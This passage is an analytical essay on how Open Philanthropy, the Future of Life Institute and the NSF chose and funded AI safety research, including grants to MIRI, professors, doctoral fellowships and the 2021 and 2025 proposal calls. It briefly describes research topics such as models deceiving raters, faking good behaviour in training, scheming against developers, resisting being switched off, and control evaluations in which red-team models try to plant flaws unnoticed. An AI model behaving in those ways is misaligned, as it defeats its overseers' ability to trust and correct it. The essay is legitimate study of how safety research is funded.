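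Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in February 2022 and appears to have given MIRI no general support after the two-year grant of 2020. This is weak evidence of how it judged agent foundations by then, because MIRI may not have needed the money. MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025, and it still had just over two years of reserves in 2024, according to MIRI (2024). Donors with cryptocurrency had also given it substantial sums in boom years. By the time it raised money again, MIRI had turned from research towards advocacy, so the $10 million donation from Dustin Moskovitz reported in MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) is weak evidence of his view of theory.

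### Whose judgement counted

These grants are strong evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund research that outsiders could not easily judge. It first funded MIRI even though its reviewers disliked most of the papers and its advisers doubted the whole agenda. It then gave much more after a single favourable review. General support over the five years came to $14.6 million, about two-fifths of what the Long-Term Future Fund gave to all its grantees from 2017 onwards. MIRI could spend this money on theory that it did not publish. It could also spend it on machine learning, workshops and internships, so the total overstates what Open Philanthropy spent on agent foundations.

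However, the people who changed MIRI's funding were mostly not those who knew its subject best. Christiano had the longest experience of these problems, and his relative optimism in 2016 helped to justify a grant a third the size of the annual sum under discussion. The later enthusiast's standing in machine learning had more effect on MIRI's funding. Open Philanthropy could assess a theorist's argument only through people it already trusted, and it gave extra weight to one whom mainstream researchers admired. Most careful funders would probably do the same with work they could not follow, but it makes a theorist's income depend on whether someone in another field admires the work.

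Open Philanthropy's reasons for supporting MIRI would also have helped few other theorists. An unknown researcher with an equally good definition of trust would not have spent 15 years publicising the alignment problem, helped to start other organisations, or spent months answering a funder's questions. She would have had no team to turn two unimpressive papers into a better one while the funder was deciding.

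## How Open Philanthropy chose professors and doctoral students

MIRI had to persuade Open Philanthropy's reviewers paper by paper. University professors had already established reputations in their own fields, and Open Philanthropy relied heavily on those reputations. It began funding them in 2015 by adding money to a competition run by another organisation.

### The Future of Life Institute's competition

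The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk then promised it $10 million for research, and the institute opened a competition for about $6 million of that. The institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) promised peer review like that of the big American science agencies. Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words and a full list of their publications. Those who passed this stage submitted proposals of up to 15 pages and named three referees. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them.

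These are roughly the safeguards that Dunja later wanted for MIRI, so the competition gives some idea of their effect on unusual research. The institute asked applicants to list the publications, software or other output they would produce each year, a requirement that is easier for experimenters to meet. But it did not require earlier publications on the subject, and it accepted risky projects if success would matter enough. It also wanted work that was too speculative or too far from the mainstream for other funders, and thought that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for NSF or DARPA funding.

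There were nearly 300 applicants, and 37 projects won grants. MIRI won two, one for Benya Fallenstein's work on aligning very capable systems and one for Katja Grace's on forecasting AI. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* lists *Logical Induction*, under a longer working title, among the results of Fallenstein's grant. So an academic panel helped pay for the paper that later brought MIRI its $3.75 million. This shows that such panels can fund theory, at least when the call for proposals invites it.

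GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains Open Philanthropy's contribution, praised the panel for favouring neither mainstream academia nor the existing safety field. It also noted, less favourably, that some cutting-edge topics, such as deep learning (the training of large neural networks), were somewhat under-represented. Low budgets may have been part of the reason. The institute had told finalists that it expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a higher rate still for $100,000 ones. Some strong proposals from leading institutions then dropped out. A rule like this favours theorists, who need little besides a salary, over laboratories that must pay several students, so it may have helped theory more than any stated preference could have.

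### What the extra $1,186,000 bought

Musk's contribution was capped, and the institute had to spend it evenly over three years, which made one- and two-year projects awkward to fund. Open Philanthropy thought good proposals would go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. Its adviser Dario Amodei also joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy believed would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten of them advanced and four won grants.

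In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been "below the bar" when they decided to contribute. Judging by first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Staff mostly avoided naming projects to protect reputations, so an outsider can't tell whether the additional money favoured experiments or theory. The count of eight is also uncertain, because the institute might have funded some of these projects anyway by cutting other grants.

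Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four of its projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine others were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

Open Philanthropy cited the Future of Life Institute's totals of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops as a rough indication of how many researchers the grants had exposed to safety ideas. The grants paid for 15 of the workshops, and the institute also counted workshops that grantees had only attended. Neither total measures progress on safety, and the first doesn't show that the papers were about safety. Open Philanthropy wanted results that were easy to measure from itself as well as from its grantees. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*,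 a talk about the funder's strategy, Dewey conceded that growing the field might not be the right aim, but said it provided "something to measure and track".

### Grants to professors

From 2016 Open Philanthropy also gave large grants directly to universities. Six of them show what it was looking for.

| Recipient | First grant | Initial research topics |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (Stuart Russell) | $5,555,550 over five years | Learning human values from behaviour; how ideal values might be structured |
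| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now Mila (Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau, Doina Precup) | $2,400,000 over four years | Several proposed directions, with freedom to choose others |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 over four years | Robots given badly specified objectives |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 over four years | Resistance to attacks; verification; systems that know what they don't know |
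| Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | $1,145,000 over three years | Generative models for robustness and interpretability |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1,111,000 over three years | Robustness; learning values; combining people's preferences |

These come to $13.0 million. Russell's centre received another $11.96 million in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). Open Philanthropy also renewed Liang's grant for $1.5 million and gave the Montreal institute a further $2 million, bringing the total to about $28.5 million, nearly twice what MIRI received.

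Open Philanthropy chose Russell mainly for his standing in the field and his focus on AI risk. He had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016) called him more focused on the relevant risks than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic" its staff knew of. It listed research topics that the centre "may focus on", including conceptual questions about ideal value systems, so a grant based mainly on who Russell was could also fund work close to philosophy. Staff recorded one forecast, which covered the centre's spending and reputation but not its discoveries. They gave a 50 per cent chance that, within two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one relevant technical adviser would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

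Open Philanthropy (2017) described Bengio's group as "one of the world's preeminent deep learning labs" and expected talented students to pass through it on their way to other universities and companies. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reservations about his research plan, but staff were "not especially concerned about this" because they thought disagreement was normal in a new field. They would have considered the grant worthwhile even if he had done exactly what he proposed. Although the laboratory already had plenty of money, Bengio said he could productively use $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy granted the full amount.

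Open Philanthropy gave Liang's plan more attention. It first paid him $25,000 to spend time on its questions, and two technical advisers then read his proposal. Both recommended the grant, though they disagreed with him and with each other about parts of the proposal. Liang argued that he could make "empirically verifiable progress" on his topics, and that the principles he found were reasonably likely to apply to catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that any benefit for catastrophic risks would be much harder to evaluate. It thought the most likely reason for not renewing the grant was that Liang might decide alignment research didn't suit him or his students.

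Open Philanthropy gave professors more benefit of the doubt than it had given MIRI. It had offered MIRI less money and asked for a stronger case after its advisers doubted the agenda, but when it disagreed with a professor, it left the research plan open and kept talking. It did set some conditions for professors, including meetings with Liang about every six months and a warning that it would probably not renew Bengio's grant if half the money went to directions it found unpromising.

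A funder has a reasonable argument for using reputation, because in the earlier model of a reviewer with noisy scores, a strong reputation works like a second score with a smaller error. But reputation in machine learning measures the ability to do machine learning. It is a much worse guide to which safety problems matter, and that was what the advisers and the professors disagreed about. Open Philanthropy also wanted its grants to bring in students and respectability, and MIRI could supply less of either.

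### The AI Fellowship

In 2018 Open Philanthropy began funding doctoral students in AI and machine learning. Its AI Fellowship covered tuition and fees and gave each student a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research expenses every year, usually until the fifth year of the doctorate.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
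| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | Not stated | 11 | $1,840,000 |

Forty students received a total of about $8.7 million. In 2021, selectors accepted one applicant in a hundred. Applicants that year had to supply letters of recommendation, which were due a week after the application (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). A student whose department considered her idea odd would still have needed to find professors willing to recommend her.

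When Open Philanthropy announced the first class of fellows, it said selectors had looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of research. It did not say how much each criterion counted. An interest is a much weaker requirement than a record of safety research, or even a plan to do some. UCSB GradPost told students in *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) that the programme was open to "any research topic within AI". However, Open Philanthropy described two scholarships it awarded separately in 2018, worth about $159,000 together, as part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified" researchers.

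The early classes suggest that technical promise mattered most. One 2018 fellow, Noam Brown, had built the first AI system to beat top players at no-limit poker. In the 2020 class, Cody Coleman was trying to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce, and Dami Choi wanted to make neural network training faster, more reliable and easier to interpret. Cheaper and faster training could lead to dangerous systems sooner. The same class included Dan Hendrycks, who was already studying how to measure whether a model's behaviour agrees with human values.

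In the profiles that Open Philanthropy published, more of the later fellows used the word "alignment" or a related form such as "aligned". None of the seven fellows did in 2018, one of ten did in 2020, and seven of eleven did in 2022. Co-funding may explain part of the rise. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022), the Future of Life Institute, which had its own fellowships for research on existential safety, paid half the cost of five fellows that year. Three of the other six used the word, which is still a clear increase for such small numbers, though students may simply have learned a fashionable term.

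The 2022 class was the last. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published its reason for stopping or a count of how many fellows went on to work on safety. Among the best-known fellows, Hendrycks went on to lead the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, while Brown worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. Hendrycks already described his research as safety work when he was chosen, so the fellowship may not have drawn him into the field.

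### Whether prestige built a field

Open Philanthropy thought respected academics were worth funding because, if a famous professor took up AI safety, students could study it without harming their careers. Other researchers would then encounter the subject at conferences, and eventually public agencies would fund it too. Open Philanthropy hoped that Russell's centre would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. As evidence, it cited its impression, from an unfinished study of field-building, that successful philanthropic efforts very commonly created new academic centres. Unsuccessful efforts may have created just as many, so this doesn't show that centres make success more likely.

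The best early evidence for the theory comes from the NSF, to which Open Philanthropy later gave money for safety research. An NSF programme director contacted Russell, partly because of the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI. Russell then argued for putting language like the institute's into an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell might have somewhat more influence over public agencies than it had thought. It also credited the 2015 grants with supporting a useful safety workshop that Steinhardt ran at a leading machine learning conference in 2016.

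Bengio's case is less clear. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" of the issue three years earlier, and thought a Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another gave much of the credit to Bengio's student David Krueger, who ran safety meetings at the laboratory. If they were right, Bengio was interested before Open Philanthropy's grant, and the grant at most helped him act on that interest. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* now names Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton as prominent researchers who turned towards safety. Russell was already working on these risks when his centre opened, and Hinton received none of the six grants above.

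The evidence on students fits the amplification argument better. By 2022 Krueger was supervising two of the new fellows at Cambridge. Chris Maddison, a fellow in 2018, was co-supervising another by 2020. Of the 28 fellows in the 2018, 2020 and 2022 classes, five had a supervisor who appears in the table of professors above. This supports the claim that funded professors train the next applicants, which earlier looked like the weakest part of the argument. They also began doing so sooner than the length of a five-year doctorate would suggest. The evidence doesn't show that the professors turned students away from theory, since most of these students had chosen machine learning departments for themselves.

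By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about academics submitting proposals that addressed safety in name while continuing work they would have done anyway. The papers from the 2015 competition give some grounds for this concern. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, about systems that do not learn to resist being switched off, is clearly distinct from ordinary machine learning. But a paper by Aijun Bai and Russell groups similar situations together so that a planning program can look further ahead. This looks a lot like research aimed at making AI more capable, which the competition had excluded, though one such paper proves little about the rest of a large laboratory's work.

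Professors Liang, Levine and Dragan each planned to spend only about 20 per cent of their research time on the funded project. Machine learning researchers were already working on Liang's first topics, such as defending models against deliberately misleading inputs, and he hoped to clarify how such work related to the risks of advanced AI. That clarification could be worth funding even if his experiments hardly changed. To find out whether the grants changed what these laboratories studied or only how they described it, someone would have to compare their publications from before and after the grants with those of similar laboratories that received none.

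The ideas that entered universities were mostly ones that machine learning departments could use. The Fellowship's advice on research topics came from people at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, among others, and Open Philanthropy asked readers to imagine powerful systems built by the methods most common at the time. None of the 28 fellows' profiles mentions agent foundations. The rules allowed students to choose it, but a student who wanted to spend her doctorate defining trust between an agent and its successor would first have needed a supervisor who considered the topic sensible.

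## What Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2025 calls asked for

Open Philanthropy's open calls began with research topics, but when it funded professors directly, it chose the person first and was flexible about the research plan. In 2021 it published four research directions and invited anyone to propose a project. In 2025 it did the same with 21 research areas and a larger budget. The calls show in some detail which technical work the field's largest funder wanted and what it expected applicants to write in their proposals.

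### Four directions in deep learning

The 2021 call covered only projects that worked with deep learning systems. Beckstead and Bergal wrote that they were focusing on a future in which advanced AI consists of large neural networks, and that rewarding such networks according to human ratings could fail in several ways. A task might be too complex for people to rate well, or a system might learn to deceive its raters. A system might also behave well in training but competently pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions, or deliberately behave well in training so that people would deploy it.

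Applicants had to fit their project into one of four directions:

1. Measuring and forecasting risks, such as unexpected abilities that appear as models grow.
2. Improving human feedback, so that people can train models on tasks that are too difficult or expensive to rate directly.
3. Interpretability, especially methods that could work on larger models.
4. Truthful and honest AI, meaning models that avoid falsehoods and report what they believe while still scoring well on standard benchmarks.

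The fourth direction allowed some conceptual work, because applicants could propose new definitions if these would be fruitful for machine learning research. A philosopher could have applied with a definition of honesty for language models, but a definition of trust between an agent and its successor did not obviously fit any of the four directions.

Before opening the call, Open Philanthropy posted a draft on the Alignment Forum and asked for comments, though it warned that it was unlikely to add or remove directions. One reader asked whether a later call would cover work that applied equally well to other kinds of AI system, and suspected that a lot of useful, underfunded research was of this sort. Staff replied that they were open to suggestions and would consider general proposals within the listed directions, but would judge them on how well they addressed the problems of deep learning.

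Applications were to be two to five pages long. Applicants had to outline their planned steps, including any experiments, describe what people would learn from a good outcome, and explain how that outcome would reduce the risk of AI systems taking power from humanity. Beckstead and Bergal wanted applicants to spend most of that space on the steps and the outcome, but promised to examine the explanation of impact critically. They expected many details to be uncertain at the start. They also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models, a small subsidy that only applicants running experiments could use.

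Grants could reach $1 million over two years, and grantees had to send a three-page progress report every six months. This was a mild requirement, since Open Philanthropy didn't ask for published papers and a theorist can explain in three pages why a definition failed. The rule that grants would not be renewed probably mattered more, although Open Philanthropy said it might invite outstanding grantees to apply for more funding. An independent researcher has to find another funder when a grant ends, unlike a professor, who still has a salary.

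### Who received the $16.6 million

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records awards of $16,604,737 in April 2022, more than the combined total of the five grants Open Philanthropy gave MIRI between 2016 and 2020.

| Direction | Named recipients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | David McAllester, Michael Wellman |
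| Improving human feedback | 7 | Samuel Bowman, Victor Veitch |
| Interpretability | 6 | Surya Ganguli, Roger Grosse |
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 | David Blei, David Krueger |
| Other | 1 | Chelsea Finn |

If these 24 people were the only recipients, the average grant was about $692,000. Twenty-three of them worked at universities or similar academic institutions. The other, Peter Clark, was at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. The list includes no independent researchers and nobody from a company, although both had been welcome to apply.

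The wording of the call was therefore a better guide to which topics won than to who won. Open Philanthropy sorted all but one of the named projects under a direction listed in the call. It is harder to tell why almost no non-academics won, because Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published who applied. Independent researchers may have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund instead, or sent weaker proposals. A budget of up to $1 million over two years also suits someone with students to pay.

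One recipient, David Krueger, had been a student in Yoshua Bengio's lab, which is a small piece of evidence that funded professors train future applicants.

Very few people managed these awards. Ajeya Cotra, who took over technical grantmaking in late 2022, recalled in *New roles on my team* (2023) that Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson all left for other roles in 2021. For a time no single person was in charge. Karnofsky handled the bigger grants and Bergal the smaller ones, including the call Beckstead had started and the fellowship for doctoral students.

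Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022. If her estimate covers the same grants, the call accounted for roughly two-thirds of that total. The decision to invite only work on deep learning had limited most of that money to that field before Bergal compared the proposals.

### Twenty-one areas in 2025

The second call opened in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if enough good applications arrived. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing to a new organisation. Staff marked eight areas as favourites and three as areas where proposals would have to meet a high standard.

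| Group of areas | Areas | Starred | Dagger | What a typical project would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Try to make a model break its rules, or to prevent this |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Test whether models fake good behaviour or hide their reasoning |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Read or change a network's internal signals |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Predict behaviour from a theory of how networks work |
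| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Clarify the risks, or propose a new way to align superintelligence |

Open Philanthropy had warned applicants that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank areas by importance. Two of the staff who announced the call had backgrounds that closely fit this warning. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, Max Nadeau had researched robustness and interpretability, and Jake Mendel had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and lists interpretability among his subjects. The groups on adversarial machine learning and model transparency contain 12 of the 21 areas and five of the eight favourites. Open Philanthropy may have hired these two because it already thought their subjects were the most promising, and it also consulted outside advisers. Still, the overlap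 is some of the most direct support for the claim that reviewers favour work resembling their own.

MATS tells prospective junior grantmakers that drafting one section of a call usually involves a time-consuming literature review and conversations with many outside experts. This makes it hard to write a section on an idea that has no literature and few experts.

The starred areas show what staff considered a good project. One was control evaluations, which test whether people could get useful work from AI models that were trying to betray them. A blue team designs a system in which models do valuable tasks under supervision. A red team then makes the models attempt a harmful side goal, such as planting a flaw in a program, before the blue team can catch them and shut them down. Proposals had to describe the tasks, the defences and a strong red team. A reviewer can see from the results how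 much useful work the system completed and how often the sabotage succeeded.

Open Philanthropy was just as exact about unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The red team receives the model's weights and some of the facts that researchers tried to delete. If it can use them to make the model recall other deleted facts, the method has failed. Criteria like these provide the feedback that Karnofsky and others asked for, because they define failure in advance.

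Staff also tried not to reward higher scores for their own sake. For research on finding the concepts a network uses, they preferred new methods to small changes that improve an established metric. Applicants who proposed applying interpretability to a practical problem had to compare it with the strongest methods that do not look inside the model. Staff also welcomed studies of why current tools fail. These were sensible precautions against the problem Google DeepMind's team had with sparse autoencoders, whose scores improved without anyone knowing how useful the improvements were.

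The list included an experimental version of a question close to agent foundations. In the area on how models make decisions, staff were more interested in whether it makes sense to describe models as having stable goals at all than in which goals a particular model has. A researcher would study this by putting a model in many situations and looking for patterns. This area had neither a star nor a dagger. An area with a dagger covered theoretical research on what agents and goals are, so the bar depended at least as much on the method as on the question.

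### The three daggers

Open Philanthropy marked three areas with a dagger: more transparent architectures, conceptual clarity about the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, which it called moonshots. It advised applicants who were considering several areas to choose one without a dagger.

For the first two, staff wrote that the topic had historically had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". They objected that moonshots had not made clear progress, especially towards methods that could compete with today's language models in the amount of computing they require. For all three, they added that they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misdirected ones.

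The requirements affected engineers as well as theorists. Applicants proposing research on transparent architectures, which is mostly engineering, had to plan on eventually building a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small public model. They also had to show that it was easier to understand than existing models. Open Philanthropy's staff evidently distrusted some projects even though they would produce plenty of measurements.

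Conceptual work had its own section, with criteria more favourable to forum writing than its dagger suggests. Open Philanthropy asked for deep engagement with existing arguments and a record of clear writing on complex topics, but not for academic publications. As examples of useful work, it linked to essays by Vanessa Kosoy on her mathematical research and by Wentworth and Nate Soares criticising other people's plans. It also said there that it might fund foundational research on agency, including which superintelligent minds would be "reflectively stable or coherent", a question very close to the problem of an agent that must trust its successor.

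A theorist working on that problem could have applied, but only with "a strong track record" of progress on philosophically challenging subjects. Staff also preferred proposals with some connection to experiments. Moonshots required a record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback. None of the starred areas required any track record, and the call encouraged people who had barely thought about a topic to apply. A newcomer could therefore get a first grant much more easily for testing language models than for thinking about agency.

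A funder that judges proposals poorly can reasonably demand a track record, since past work gives it other evidence. But the two reasons for the daggers have different implications in the earlier model of noisy scores. Low tractability, which is a claim about the research, would lower the average value of illegible proposals. The funder's lack of expertise would explain its large error in judging them.

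| Assumption about illegible proposals | Share funded |
|---|---|
| As good as experiments on average; reviewer's error of 2 | 1.3% |
| Half a standard deviation worse; error of 2 | 0.04% |
| Half a standard deviation worse; error of 0.5, as for experiments | 4.7% |

On these invented figures, a funder that was rightly pessimistic about tractability would still support over a hundred times as many theoretical proposals if it could judge them as precisely as experimental ones. Real expertise would probably not reduce the error that far, but the calculation suggests that hiring a specialist could matter more than changing anyone's mind about tractability. A specialist might also change people's minds, because those who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones can judge tractability by little except the field's slow progress so far.

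### The theory that Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy set a high bar for theoretical work even though it considered theory important. It wrote that many current safety techniques would probably break down as AI became much more capable than people, and that lasting safety seemed to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. It acknowledged that such research often takes many years or even decades to produce usable techniques, but thought there might be enough time. The usual length of a project under the call was six months to two years.

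One of the eight starred areas was theoretical work on estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by ordinary testing. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations. A company that tests it on 100,000 random conversations has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public then has a billion conversations with the model, about 100 of them should end in catastrophe.

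Researchers have two main ways to estimate how often a network will produce a rare bad output. In importance sampling, they choose inputs that make the bad output more likely, then correct the estimate for that choice. In activation extrapolation, they build a statistical description of the network's internal signals on ordinary inputs and use it to calculate how often the bad output should occur. When Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared the two, importance sampling did better. Open Philanthropy was still more enthusiastic about activation extrapolation, because it might work even when the dangerous inputs are too rare or too complicated for anyone to find.

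It also preferred test cases where researchers could check their estimates against the true probability, found by brute-force sampling. This makes work in the area easier to judge than most theoretical work. Staff called the area a favourite for "researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds", and a mathematician could apply without knowing any philosophy of agents.

The other area in the same group, the theoretical study of inductive biases, had neither a star nor a dagger. Many different networks can fit the same training data, and a training method's inductive biases are its tendencies to produce some of them more often than others. A network that schemes against its developers could still look good on the data. Staff wanted theories that could estimate how likely training is to produce such networks.

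Open Philanthropy required applicants to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and to verify that real neural networks did not commonly violate their theoretical claims. Ideally, applicants would run experiments throughout, first on small simplified models and then on language models as early as possible. Staff thought it was more sensible, where possible, to answer questions about today's models "by running thorough experiments than by doing math or theorizing". They accepted that experiments could not answer some questions, such as whether any possible input would make a model misbehave, and expected theory to become more necessary as AI improved.

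Such a rule would have excluded *Logical Induction*, the MIRI paper that won over Open Philanthropy's anonymous reviewer in 2017, because it makes no testable claim about neural networks. The rule suits theories of training, which ought to be right about how networks learn. It makes less sense for a question such as what a trustworthy successor would be, because a researcher may want to answer it for an ideal case before asking whether any real system comes close.

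Planning grants were the call's best offer to people with unusual ideas, but they were available only for moonshots, an area that Open Philanthropy had advised most people to avoid. Open Philanthropy expected to consider grants of three or six months, which would let an applicant write out a plan, talk to advisers, look for partners and occasionally run a small pilot. They would also let the funder judge the idea again before making a large commitment. In the model, giving every applicant a second independent judgement, as noisy as the first, would raise the share of illegible proposals funded from 1.3 to 4.2 per cent.

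### What other researchers missed on the list

Open Philanthropy also posted its guide on the Alignment Forum, as *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, and asked for comments on its priorities. The most detailed criticism came from someone who works on training methods. They were glad to see the call but sad that so little of it concerned how to build a system that does what its developer intended. Most areas seemed to them to be about evaluating models, or about basic science that might be useful later.

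The commenter wanted more work on using debate to train models and on MONA, which rewards a model for steps an overseer approves of, regardless of later outcomes. This reduces the incentive for tricks whose benefits come several steps later. The commenter conceded that such projects need nearly state-of-the-art models and a lot of computing power, suit companies better than universities, and would give a funder "fewer papers per $".

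Another researcher doubted that donors should pay for this, arguing that companies would adopt the methods anyway if they improved products and ignore them otherwise, so outside researchers should attempt something more like the moonshots. The first commenter answered that a company trying MONA for the first time in an emergency would do it badly, because nobody would have worked out how to give good approval. After more discussion, the sceptic added a note to their original comment admitting they had been at least somewhat wrong.

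Their disagreement points to a bias towards experiments that a university group can afford. Testing a finished model for bad behaviour costs much less than training a new one, so a call aimed largely at academics will attract more proposals for tests, even if training methods matter more. The disagreement has little to do with legibility, since both of them were discussing experiments.

### What is known about the 2025 awards

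Open Philanthropy (2025) described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for safety funding. It does not seem to have published the result. There is apparently no public count of applications, total for the awards, or breakdown by subject or type of applicant, so the share that went to theorists or to people outside universities is unknown.

Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million award from the call to the nonprofit Redwood Research, to support its collaborations with outside researchers on related projects. Open Philanthropy also gave $1,557,000 to Timaeus, which it described as using a mathematical approach called singular learning theory to study how training data and network design determine a model's behaviour in new situations. This subject closely fits the area on inductive biases, but the grant record does not show whether the money came through the call.

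The $40 million planned for the call would have been about a quarter of the technical team's 2025 total, which MATS puts at more than $150 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the funder also finds most of its grantees itself. The wording of a call may therefore be weak evidence of where most of the money went.

The objection is right about total spending, and the 2022 awards show that a call's eligibility rules can be a poor guide even to its own results. But a call also affects people who never receive a decision. Applicants in 2025 had only the wording to guide them. Open Philanthropy told undecided applicants to choose an area without a dagger, and some presumably did, so it would have seen fewer moonshots even if it later treated every one generously.

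### Coefficient Giving in 2026

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, a name it said better described a funder and adviser working with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before. The change could give AI safety researchers fewer separate chances to get funding. If more donors rely on the same grantmakers, one team's doubts about a theorist may lose her several possible sources of money.

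The largest awards of 2026 look very different from the 2025 list. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, which combines theory with experiments, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. Together the two grants are more than four times the planned budget of the whole 2025 call. Redwood Research, which does experimental work, was also to receive more than $70 million over two years, on the recommendation of Mendel and his colleague Matt MacDermott.

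The funder spent far more on theory than the daggers suggested it would. Its grants are more consistent with a preference for work that is easy to evaluate. Others can check a mathematician's proofs, and every grantmaker can recognise a Fields Medal, though the medal is evidence of mathematical ability and not of judgement about which safety problems matter. An unknown researcher who is still working out a definition has neither a proof to check nor a well-known prize.

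In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser explained that many critical gaps had attracted no good proposals, so the AI teams had shifted from waiting for applications towards deciding what the field lacked and recruiting someone to build it. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Coefficient Giving expects to open more calls on AI governance but has not decided when. In a hiring notice for several other teams, Coefficient Giving (2026) wrote that it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate. Before the 2025 call, however, Favaloro's technical team had reported being surprised to find few excellent projects that were ready to fund.

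Applicants can also miss out on funding because the funder changes its plans after a call closes. Coefficient Giving stopped taking proposals on AI for forecasting on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, according to its *Request for Proposals*, it was winding down the fund behind the call. It promised to finish evaluating the proposals but expected to support fewer projects than it had announced.

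Through *Project Tailwind*, its newest open call for AI safety, Coefficient Giving is looking for entrepreneurs to start ambitious organisations, and it offers a bounty to people who refer successful founders. Staff want institutions like aviation's accident investigators and medicine's trial regulators. A theorist with a plan for an institute might do well with the funder, as Tsimerman did through direct conversations. A theorist who wants a salary and three quiet years to work on a definition would probably do better with a smaller fund.

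## What the US National Science Foundation required

Open Philanthropy also helped to fund an NSF programme, but its staff had no say over the awards. In February 2023 the NSF invited proposals on the safety of "learning-enabled systems", meaning any system with machine-learned parts, from a self-driving car to a chatbot. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency planned to spend $20 million over two rounds. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the NSF to pass on to the winners, a quarter of the total if the $20 million included it.

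The National Science Foundation, a government agency with different reviewers, made different choices from the private grantmakers. This would be expected if the pull towards machine learning came mainly from the habits of a few private grantmakers, but theorists of agency did not obviously benefit.

### Who could apply and who decided

The NSF offered Foundation grants of up to $800,000 over three years and Synergy grants of up to $1.5 million over four. It expected to award up to five Foundation grants and four Synergy grants in each round. If all nine were awarded at the maximum size, they would use the full $10 million it had set aside for the round.

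American universities could apply on behalf of their faculty, and so could nonprofit research organisations based in the United States. MIRI could probably have applied as a nonprofit. Companies and theorists without an employer could not apply. The NSF also barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

The NSF reviewed the proposals in its usual way. A programme officer normally chooses three to ten outside experts in the proposal's field, and applicants can suggest reviewers or name people they want excluded. The officer weighs the reviewers' ratings and comments and makes a recommendation to a division director. The donors could observe the review, read unsigned reviews and later see the grantees' progress reports, but the NSF made the awards. It aimed to answer applicants within six months.

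Dunja, the philosopher who criticised the MIRI grant, had asked for most of this. Each applicant also received the reviews word for word, with the reviewers' names removed. But the NSF keeps its reviews confidential, and Dunja had also wanted the public to see a funder's reasons.

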